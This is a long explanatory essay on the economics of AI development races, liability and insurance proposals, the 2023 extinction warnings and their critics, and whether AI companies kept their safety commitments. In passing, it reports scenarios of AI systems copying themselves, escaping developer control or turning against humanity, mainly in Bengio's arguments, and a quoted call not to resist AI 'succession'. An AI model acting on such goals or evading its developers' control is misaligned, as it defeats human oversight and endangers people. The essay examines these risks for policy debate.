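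In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, numerically models the race from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that beats human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power it devotes to making AI more capable, while the share for safety research stays at 5%. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of every laboratory. If there is no catastrophe, a laboratory that arrives earlier has a better chance of a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

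| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, but a head start wins nothing | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
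| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan explains the gap by asking how much danger a month's delay must remove before anyone accepts it. Under a rule common to all the laboratories, the threshold is 0.25%, their monthly discount rate on later income. A racing laboratory requires 8.3%: 0.25% from the same discount rate, 0.5% because it counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5% because it might lose the prize to a rival.

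These figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing laboratories would spend 50% on capability, and then set the pull of the prize to fit those numbers. The model therefore shows how strong the pull would have to be under these assumptions, but doesn't measure its actual strength. If the chance of catastrophe while racing is 25%, a common rule still cuts it to 3.8%, but the contest for the prize accounts for only 20% to 69% of the gap, depending on the order in which Gan removes the two causes, compared with 39% to 91% in the main case.

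The result also depends on what the laboratories learn in the extra time. Gan assumes that a year of safety research cuts all later danger by almost two thirds. Without that learning, a delay would only prolong exposure to a dangerous system, so the laboratories would not slow down, either on their own or under a common rule.

If one laboratory cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule on its own, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful that rivals would follow a firm that made a credible commitment to slow down. In Gan's model, whether rivals follow depends on the size of the prize relative to what a losing laboratory keeps. When the prize is relatively small, rivals may respond to slight restraint by speeding up. A voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not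 last, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it.

More safety work does not remove the incentive to race either. In Gan's model, if every laboratory must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing laboratories raise their capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Adding a shared speed limit to the same safety spending lowers it to 4%. Gan therefore argues that the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for audits but sets no speed limit, could reduce the danger without slowing the race.

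In Gan's model, perfect openness works as well as a common rule. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research added. Gan concedes that real releases come late and leave some work private, and that foreign rivals can read them too. The model covers only the danger of AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and leaves out what criminals might do with published findings.

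### When firms can watch each other

The laboratories in Gan's model fix their research spending at the start, whereas real companies can see some of what a rival is doing and change course. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor also paused. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

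Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from that exchange. In their model, two firms improve their technology until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Development creates a risk of disaster, which ends once both firms have stopped. At each moment, a firm can compare the percentage increase in profits from further development with the chance that this development would cause a disaster. If the risk is low, the firm continues whatever its rival does, but if the risk is high, it wants to stop as long as its rival stops too.

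If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that their rival is rational, neither goes past the point at which the risk outweighs the extra profit, because a firm that stops there can count on its rival to see this and stop too. They may still go further than a monopolist would. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, since stopping first does little good when the rival doesn't find out in time. They will do so if each has too little trust in the other's rationality. Better monitoring can backfire for a while, because a firm that expects to learn of its rival's decision quickly may wait for that news before stopping.

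The same economists let firms slow down and speed up again in a later paper. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that safety research advances at a steady rate. There is a risk of disaster only when the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of it. Firms that pace themselves stay level with safety and run no risk. The authors find three cases:

- At low risk, the firms race, and lasting pacing from a level start is not an equilibrium.
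- At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- At high risk, pacing can last, but it is no longer in a firm's interest to race whatever happens.

If the risk is constant, the boundary between the low and intermediate cases is the extra profit growth the firms would get if both raced instead of pacing themselves. Suppose, using invented figures, that profits would grow by 15% a year if both raced and by 5% if both paced themselves. The firms would then race at any yearly risk below 10%. Most people would presumably find a 9% yearly risk of catastrophe intolerable, but the firms in the model lose only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace themselves more readily if they also counted the losses to society.

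At intermediate risk, both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. In one of the paper's calculations, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

The threat of a future race can keep firms careful. This can happen in the invented example if the two firms compete every year. Suppose each firm stays careful until the other goes fast, then goes fast every year after that. Compared with staying careful, a firm that goes fast first gains 26 that year and loses 8 in every later year. Staying careful is better for the firm if it values next year's income at 77% or more of this year's.

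Pacing works only if firms can detect cheating. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so a firm could race in secret and build a lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in a wide range of intermediate cases, pacing lasts only if the time between building a model and revealing it is short enough. They suggest that an embedded evaluator, such as the non-profit METR, could shorten that time by reporting on unreleased models. When risk is low, an evaluator would not help, because firms would rather race even if they could see everything their rivals were doing.

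Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, whereas here it usually helps. In their model, teams race only once, and a team that knows how strong its rival is can judge how much safety is worth giving up. Here, a firm can respond to news that a rival has slowed down by slowing down too, provided there is still time.

### Where profit pays for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, views competition more favourably after studying the companies that buy AI. In his example, several travel agencies use one developer's model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The developer first decides how much safety training to give the model, and the agencies negotiate their fees. Each agency can then add its own safety training before they compete for customers.

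A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take sales from the others. The agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's joint profits. The developer may spend too little, because its training improves every agency's chatbot but it recovers only part of the benefit through fees. Competition also lowers profits, which leaves agencies with less to gain from safety, so total spending on it can fall. In this model, a legal minimum never lowers safety spending, and a high enough minimum raises it. If the minimum is too strict, agencies could give up the chatbot or the developer could be forced out of the market.

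Tsoy excludes catastrophes and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives a reason to expect the market to treat catastrophes and smaller errors differently. When a product harms its buyers, market pressure adds to the threat of lawsuits. A law firm will stop paying for a model that invents court cases, but strangers whom an attacker harms with the model's help aren't customers who can stop paying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes related market failures in which the harm may be spread thinly, arrive late or fall on third parties, sometimes in another country.

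A developer's fear for its reputation may not make it careful enough, because one accident can ruin the reputation of a whole industry. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did this to American nuclear power. Trout treats this as a collective action problem, since each firm pays for its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rivals.

### Making firms pay in advance

The law professor Gabriel Weil accepts that ordinary damages fail for the largest harms. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he said that nobody can sue after human extinction or a disaster that destroys the courts. Even after a much smaller disaster, such as an AI system killing a million people, no company could pay the damages, and no plausible insurance policy would cover them.

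In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil recommends strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if nobody can prove negligence. He also wants courts to award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, for what he calls near misses. These are accidents that a firm can afford to pay for but that have the same sort of cause as a catastrophe. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* suggests putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

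In the invented example, damages for near misses could get round the limit of 400. The figures leave out what the disaster itself costs the firm. Going fast is worth 30 and adds 4 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If it adds 40 points to the chance of a near miss, damages of 75 per near miss cancel the gain, and the firm can afford them. If it adds only 8 points, the damages have to be 375, which is nearly everything the firm owns. If it adds only 4 points, as it does for disasters, the damages are back at 750 and the firm can't pay.

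The method therefore fails for a danger that gives no warning, as Weil acknowledges in a post for LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI. He also says in the post that courts could not reasonably hold a laboratory responsible for prompting its rivals to race. Weil agrees in a reply to a comment that firms might learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without reducing the larger danger. He would base punitive damages heavily on how much preventing the smaller accident also reduces the risk of the larger one. Courts and juries would have to estimate that reduction with little evidence, and US judges might find such large awards unconstitutional.

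Compulsory insurance would make a firm pay before any accident. Suppose the law required each firm in the example to buy cover of 1,000 against a disaster, and an insurer charged what it expected to pay out. A firm with a careful rival would pay 10 if it was careful and 50 if it was fast. The extra 40 is more than the 30 that speed earns, so both firms would be careful even though each is worth only 400. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil proposes required cover that rises with a model's potentially dangerous abilities.

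But the insurer must be able to tell a careful firm from a fast one. If it charges both the same, insurance makes matters worse, because an insured firm no longer bears the loss and has less reason to prevent it. Insurers can fight this problem, known as moral hazard, by inspecting firms, refusing cover or leaving part of the loss with the customer. Trout reports that their record is mixed. Some have enforced safety codes and paid for research, while others have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged clients to hide information.

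Trout recommends requiring insurance only for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and concludes that a broader requirement would be a mistake. A single specialised insurer would provide the cover, ideally one that the AI developers own jointly. The requirement would bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research. His plan gives developers a reason to watch one another, since they would share the cost of claims, but the insurer would need enough money to cover losses that the developers could not.

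### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Gan and Tsoy both model firms that take business from one another. Gan's laboratories do it by arriving early, and Tsoy's travel agencies do it by offering a safer service at lower cost. Both models could be right about the same company, which might spend generously to stop its chatbot from giving bad advice but too little to keep a future model under control. How much it neglects the larger danger depends on how long a head start lasts, because arriving first is worth less if customers switch easily to a better model released a few months later. When Gan halves the contest's sensitivity to timing, the chance of catastrophe in the model falls from 75% to 49%.

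The models also differ over how much of the harm from a disaster the decision-makers would bear. Directors who fear for their own lives would be more careful than the invented firms. But directors may be overconfident or expect the government to rescue the company, and Trout lists both among the reasons for taking too little care.

Those who favour slowing down usually assume that safety improves with time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it improves at the same rate whether or not the firms pause. If safety researchers need more capable AI systems to study, a pause would slow their work too, and the pause would have less benefit.

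A firm that thinks the risk is low may race, and so may a firm that thinks the risk is high but expects its rivals to carry on regardless. The first would see a binding limit on everyone as an unnecessary burden, while the second might welcome it.

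## 2023 and 2024: company leaders warn of extinction and critics look for the motive

In 2019 LeCun could call the argument about dangerous machines premature because nobody knew how to design one. That position became harder to defend in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which could write working code and pass professional exams. Over the next three months, thousands of people, including the heads of three leading AI companies, signed public warnings. Many critics responded by asking what the companies stood to gain.

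### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published eight days after GPT-4's release, asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on one quickly. The laboratories were to spend the time writing shared safety rules, with outside experts auditing compliance. The letter also asked governments for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and liability for harm, among other measures. Its main complaint was about competition between the laboratories, which it described as "locked in an out-of-control race".

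Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter. Its page lists 31,810 signatures, while *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives a figure of over 50,000. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) admits that early totals were unreliable because pranksters added false names before the official launch. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reports that no executive of a major AI developer signed. Some employees did, and an early tally in *Request to AGI organizations* found seven research scientists from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

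Musk had an obvious interest in a pause that would hold back OpenAI. Soon after the letter appeared, the press reported that he was backing a competitor to ChatGPT. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that his foundation was also a major donor to the institute. It also reported that four experts cited in the letter were concerned about how it had used their research.

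Struckman and Kupiec, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed the letter, and 37 replied. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect an apocalypse. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Many wanted the attention of regulators or the public, and some hoped to give developers an excuse to slow down. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought that companies did not want to destroy the world but did not trust one another to stop, which is the problem the racing models describe. The 37 who chose to reply can't represent everyone who signed, but their answers show that signing the letter is weak evidence of fearing extinction.

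### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for a pause, a law or any other particular measure, so an executive could sign it and continue developing AI.

Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic signed the extinction statement. So did Hinton, Bengio, Russell and senior people at Microsoft. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that no leader of Meta had signed, although Meta was one of the largest AI developers.

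Defenders of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* often answer questions about motive by saying that most signatories were academics. The listed affiliations support this, but only narrowly. The table gives a hand count for the 50 signatories the center features and for the first 191 names on its longer list, which include those 50. Founders, investors and professors who also worked for a company count as having a company tie.

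| | Academics | Company tie | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 featured names | 22 | 22 | 6 |
| First 191 names | 99 | 63 | 29 |

People from industry made up 44% of the featured names and 33% of the longer list. The academics also include philosophers, lawyers and a professor of medicine, who have no special knowledge of how AI systems behave. But without the industry names, the list still has dozens of AI professors, including several who had spent their careers developing the technology.

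### Altman in Washington and Brussels

Two weeks before the statement, on 16 May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw a licence from a company that broke its safety standards. He also proposed independent audits, and tests for dangerous abilities such as copying itself and escaping its developer's control. He said the rules should not burden smaller companies or open-source projects below the threshold.

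The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which puts the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A week after the hearing, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply. He soon backed away from the threat, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) recounts. In June, TIME magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the law. In a paper it sent them in September 2022, the company argued that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. The version of the act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not automatically class general-purpose models as high-risk, but did place some duties on their developers. It is hard to tell how much OpenAI's lobbying contributed, because Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes.

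OpenAI's two positions are compatible, since a company might sincerely think that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that a much stronger model would need a licence. But they also suited OpenAI, which was asking for strict rules on future systems while resisting duties on a model it was already selling. Its argument would have moved much of the burden onto the customers who built products with that model.

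### Whether the warnings were marketing

Brian Merchant, then a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, argued in March 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was good marketing for an executive like Altman, because customers and investors would assume that software capable of ending the world could also transform a business. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* later added that most industries ask for more evidence when accused of causing harm, and that even the nuclear industry always played down the danger of a catastrophe. It treated the AI executives' openness as a new kind of trick.

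But the behaviour of other dangerous industries also counts against the marketing explanation. Tobacco and energy companies denied the harm they caused because admitting it would have frightened customers and attracted regulators. If fear sold AI, the companies with the most AI to sell should have been spreading it, but in 2023 most of them played down the danger. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. In *The New Yorker*, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, compared AI to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had already called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016.

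The explanation fits OpenAI better than it fits these companies, because OpenAI was young and needed money and recruits. In February 2015, several months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI product to advertise at the time, which suggests that he meant it. But OpenAI then presented itself to donors and researchers as the safer developer, so the fear was useful to it. By November 2023, when the company was far richer, Altman said he did not think everyone would go extinct. His public remarks don't show whether he changed his mind as he learned more or dropped the warning once it stopped helping.

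Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for evidence that talk of extinction had increased investment in AI and found none. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose almost eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, but they thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT had caused both the investment and the worry. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. Their explanation is still reasonable, since anyone could try ChatGPT and see what it did without hearing about extinction.

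A law professor who knew many of the people behind the May statement said in Undark that most of them were sincere but almost certainly had other motives too. If so, it is more useful to ask how much a warning from someone with mixed motives should change a listener's mind than to ask whether the warnings were sincere or self-interested.

### How much an interested warning is worth

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a listener is 30% confident that the danger from AI is serious before a chief executive warns about it. The listener thinks the executive would give this warning with probability 0.7 if the danger were serious and 0.5 if it were not, because the warning brings publicity either way.

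In 1,000 cases like this one, the danger would be serious in 300, and the executive would warn in 210 of those. The danger would not be serious in the other 700, and the executive would warn in 350 of those. The listener would hear 560 warnings, 210 of them correct, so hearing one should raise the listener's confidence that the danger is serious from 30% to about 38%.

Suppose the warning comes from an academic who has little to gain by it and might lose standing among colleagues. The academic would warn with probability 0.4 if the danger were serious and 0.1 if it were not, which gives 120 correct warnings and 70 mistaken ones. One warning raises the listener's confidence that the danger is serious from 30% to about 63%, even though the academic warns less often than the executive.

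The academic's warning raises the listener's confidence more because the ratio of the speaker's two probabilities is 4 for the academic and 1.4 for the executive. If the marketing charge is true, it weakens the executive's warning as evidence by pushing that ratio towards 1. At exactly 1, the listener learns nothing from the warning, and confidence stays at 30%. It would fall below 30% only if executives were *more* likely to warn when the danger was not serious, which hardly any critic has argued.

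The same arithmetic applies to a list of signatures. A second academic who had reached the same view independently would raise the listener's confidence from 63% to 87%, but one who signed only because the first did would leave it at 63%. Many signatories had read the same books and talked to one another, so a few hundred names are much weaker evidence than a few hundred independent judgments.

Hinton is closer to the academic in the example than to the executive. He left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of systems he had helped to design. When Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, later suggested that big technology companies were behind the fear of extinction, Hinton cited his own resignation as evidence against this.

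### Whether the companies wanted to shut out rivals

In October 2023 Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, so they were stirring up fear of extinction to get laws that would damage it. Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* had made a similar accusation in June. He argued that the chief executives, like the bootleggers in Yandle's story, would profit from regulation if it created a government-protected cartel that start-ups and open-source developers could not enter.

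IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) reported the objection that licensing, which Altman had proposed, could give a handful of companies a near monopoly. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan also said that the industry leaders had proposed measures that would further cement their own power. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the publicity about extinction might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times likened these calls to the way Facebook and other social media companies had asked for rules and then won a say in writing them.

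Altman's threshold would spare small start-ups, but one that grew large enough to challenge OpenAI would need a licence from a regulator that the established companies had already learned to deal with. Licensing is a more serious problem for open-weight developers, because withdrawing a licence works only if someone can take the model out of use, and a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Meta, which released Llama 2 for download in July 2023, therefore had more to lose from revocable licences than OpenAI did.

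The proposal could therefore have helped OpenAI, as Andreessen and Ng feared, but that does not show that OpenAI made it for that reason. The company's actions in Brussels fit their theory poorly, because it argued against heavy duties on every general-purpose model, which would have been a good way to burden smaller rivals with compliance costs. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a California safety bill that would have applied only to the most expensive models. This looks more like dislike of rules they did not choose than an attempt to hold back rivals. Legislators still have reason to be wary of Altman's draft, since a company that resists most binding rules but proposes one of its own has probably worked out what that rule would cost it.

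Andreessen and Ng had commercial interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that benefit from cheap open models, and Ng runs a fund that creates AI companies. Anyone who discounts Altman's warning because of his self-interest should discount their reassurance for the same reason.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected that the people warning of extinction had themselves poured billions of dollars into AI companies. She thought the warnings distracted from what those companies were already doing. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that the debate about AI was limited to too narrow a group. An essay in *Scientific American* called the companies'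 talk of existential risk posturing that misdirected regulators, and said the commitments companies had made at the White House that summer were toothless.

This objection is about priorities, so it could be right even if every executive was sincere. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan supported it by arguing that a reckless or malicious person with an AI system is far more likely to do whatever a rogue AI might one day do, and much earlier. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* made a similar point about accidents. It argued that if AI ever causes millions of deaths, for instance through a fault in a nuclear launch system, the cause is more likely to be a flawed and fairly stupid program than a superintelligent one.

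To test the claim of distraction, Swoboda and colleagues broke it into four supposed effects of talking about extinction: more hype and investment, domination of the debate by technology executives, a corporate focus on future risks, and laws about future systems in place of present ones. They found little support for any of them:

- Executives were prominent in the debate, but they usually are when governments discuss an industry, whether or not anyone mentions extinction.
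- Companies still reacted quickly to present harms that embarrassed them. In February 2024 Google took its image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures.
- President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs.
- California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophes.

They also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased. This evidence is limited because interest in everything to do with AI was growing, and attention to present harms might have grown faster if extinction had taken up fewer headlines. IT Brew mentioned an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, which found that the press gave existential risks disproportionate coverage compared with problems such as inequality. The evidence counts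 against the claim that governments neglected present harms, but it does not show how much attention those harms lost. Swoboda and colleagues accept some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

Much of what each side wants would address both present harms and possible catastrophes. An essay in TIME gave the example of independent audits, which had already exposed bias in facial recognition and might also catch a model that could replicate itself. Liability could deter both wrongful arrests and disasters. The pause letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs before loss of control. The harms can also share a cause, since a company that rushes out a product without proper testing can end up with a biased model or a dangerous one.

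The two groups do disagree about where regulation should begin. A law that covers only very capable AI systems would not help someone whom a simple scoring program had wrongly denied a job. People who care mostly about present harms have good reason to reject such a law as a substitute for the rules they want, but they need not oppose having both.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 in Toronto, Bengio and Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, debated LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. About two thirds of the audience thought it did before the debate, and slightly fewer did afterwards. This small shift towards LeCun and Mitchell reflects how persuasive the speakers were that evening, and is hardly evidence about the danger itself.

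Mitchell thought the threat was speculative. In an interview the following year, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, she said she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The usual reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which allows for a system that understands human values without sharing them.

Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reported that LeCun agreed human-level AI was coming but said, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." He had also relied on this prediction in his argument with Russell. In 2019 the psychologist Steven Pinker had given much the same advice about an imagined doomsday computer, saying "don't build one". By 2023 there was some evidence against LeCun's prediction. Three weeks before the debate, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a sentence about the risk of extinction from AI, and all three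 companies kept building it.

LeCun could answer that these companies saw the danger in later systems and would stop before they built them. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan wrote that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. Defenders replied that a company that stopped alone would let a less careful rival take the lead. That is a coherent reason to continue, but it undermines LeCun's prediction, because it would still apply when the next system to be built was the dangerous one.

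LeCun's prediction also depends on who "we" includes. According to Jacobin, the Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent AI from driving people extinct as "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI through rewards, said that AI might displace humanity and that "we should not resist succession". Few people in the field say such things, but the prediction has to hold for everyone who has the means to build a dangerous system.

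### Bengio's replies

Bengio had tried to mediate between LeCun and Russell in 2019. In 2023 he sided with those warning of the danger, and he spent much of the next two years answering objections on his website. He had no AI company to promote, and his warnings cast doubt on the value of his own life's work. In an essay of August 2023 he wrote that AI researchers found it painful to consider that they might be contributing to something destructive, and that this strongly tempted them to accept reassuring arguments. Motives can therefore also distort the judgment of people who play down the danger.

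*How Rogue AIs May Arise*, from May 2023, argued that a machine with human-level intelligence is possible because the brain is a biological machine. A computer with the same ability to learn would then surpass people, because it can take in far more data and share what it learns with other computers almost instantly. It could be dangerous if it also acted on its own goals and those goals did not include human welfare. The essay argued that this could happen without a mistake by a leading laboratory. Even if researchers discovered how to make such a system safe, one person or group with access to the technology could deliberately give it a destructive goal. This responds directly to LeCun, whose prediction was about what responsible engineers would do.

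In July 2023 Bengio told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that he put the chance of a catastrophe at around 20%. He had built the figure from separate estimates:

1. a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade;
2. a better than 50% chance that AI systems, or people using them, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale;
3. perhaps a 50% chance that humanity would fail to hold off the attack.

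Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of all three is their product. If the second probability is just over 50%, the product is about 12.5%. For the product to reach 20%, the second probability has to be about 80%, because 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2.

The calculation is useful mainly for showing where people disagree. LeCun could accept the first number and reject the second. Someone who put all three at 30% would get 2.7%, and nobody had data that could rule out either set of numbers. The figure also includes attacks by people who use AI as a weapon, so it is not an estimate of the chance that AI itself takes over, though news reports often treat such numbers that way.

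Bengio published his longest reply, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, in July 2024. He told those who trusted companies to build only well-behaved systems that safety and profit often coincide but sometimes don't. His examples were fossil-fuel companies' effect on the climate and the conduct of drug companies before governments regulated them properly. He thought that the more uncertain a risk is, the more easily a company can play it down. He told those who feared that attention to catastrophic risks would distract from human rights that governments had to step in to protect people from both present harms and catastrophes.

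He also rejected the comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should outweigh everything else. A chance of 20%, or even 2%, is not tiny by government standards for aircraft or nuclear reactors. But a high estimate of the danger does not by itself favour any particular remedy. Someone could accept Bengio's 20% and still share Andreessen's suspicion of a licensing agency, if they expected the largest companies to end up running it.

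## 2023 to 2026: whether companies kept their safety promises

While critics argued about why executives were warning of extinction, the companies were also making promises about testing, security and research. These promises are better evidence than the warnings of whether companies will limit danger on their own, because outsiders can check whether companies keep them. How well outsiders can check depends on what the companies publish and what their employees are free to disclose.

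### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, to protect model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run), to reward outsiders who found flaws, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do.

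*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies. A company got a point only if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%.

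These figures only roughly measure the share of promises kept. A company that did the work but published nothing got no credit, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Other scores overstate compliance. The average for labelling AI-made images and sound was 92.2%, but half the companies made no image or sound models and so had nothing to label. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The commitments were so vague that the researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard.

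Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because with eleven zeros and no company scoring more than two of the three available points, the average can't be above 21%. Secrecy may explain some of the zeros, since detailing a company's defences would help a thief. But Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described their access controls, so the others could presumably have disclosed something too.

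Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Wang and colleagues attribute this reporting to market forces, so a company could have kept this promise without changing its behaviour. The White House set up no way to monitor the other commitments, so a company could have broken one without anybody noticing.

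### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made a more expensive promise on 5 July 2023, when it set up a team to work out how to align superintelligence. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to this work over four years. The amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's total computing power would shrink as the company bought more chips, falling to 2% if the total grew tenfold.

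The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* later reported, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

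Most of these witnesses were anonymous, and Leike had just fallen out with his employer. OpenAI could have answered them with figures but didn't publish any. Whatever the true share was, the team that was supposed to use the computing power over four years lasted ten months. Unlike publishing a report on capabilities, keeping this promise meant giving up computing power that OpenAI could otherwise have used for products.

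### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to name thresholds at which a model's danger would be intolerable, and was not to develop or release any model whose danger it couldn't keep below them.

Under a safety framework, a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. If a model has such an ability, the developer must add stronger safeguards before going any further. Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months.

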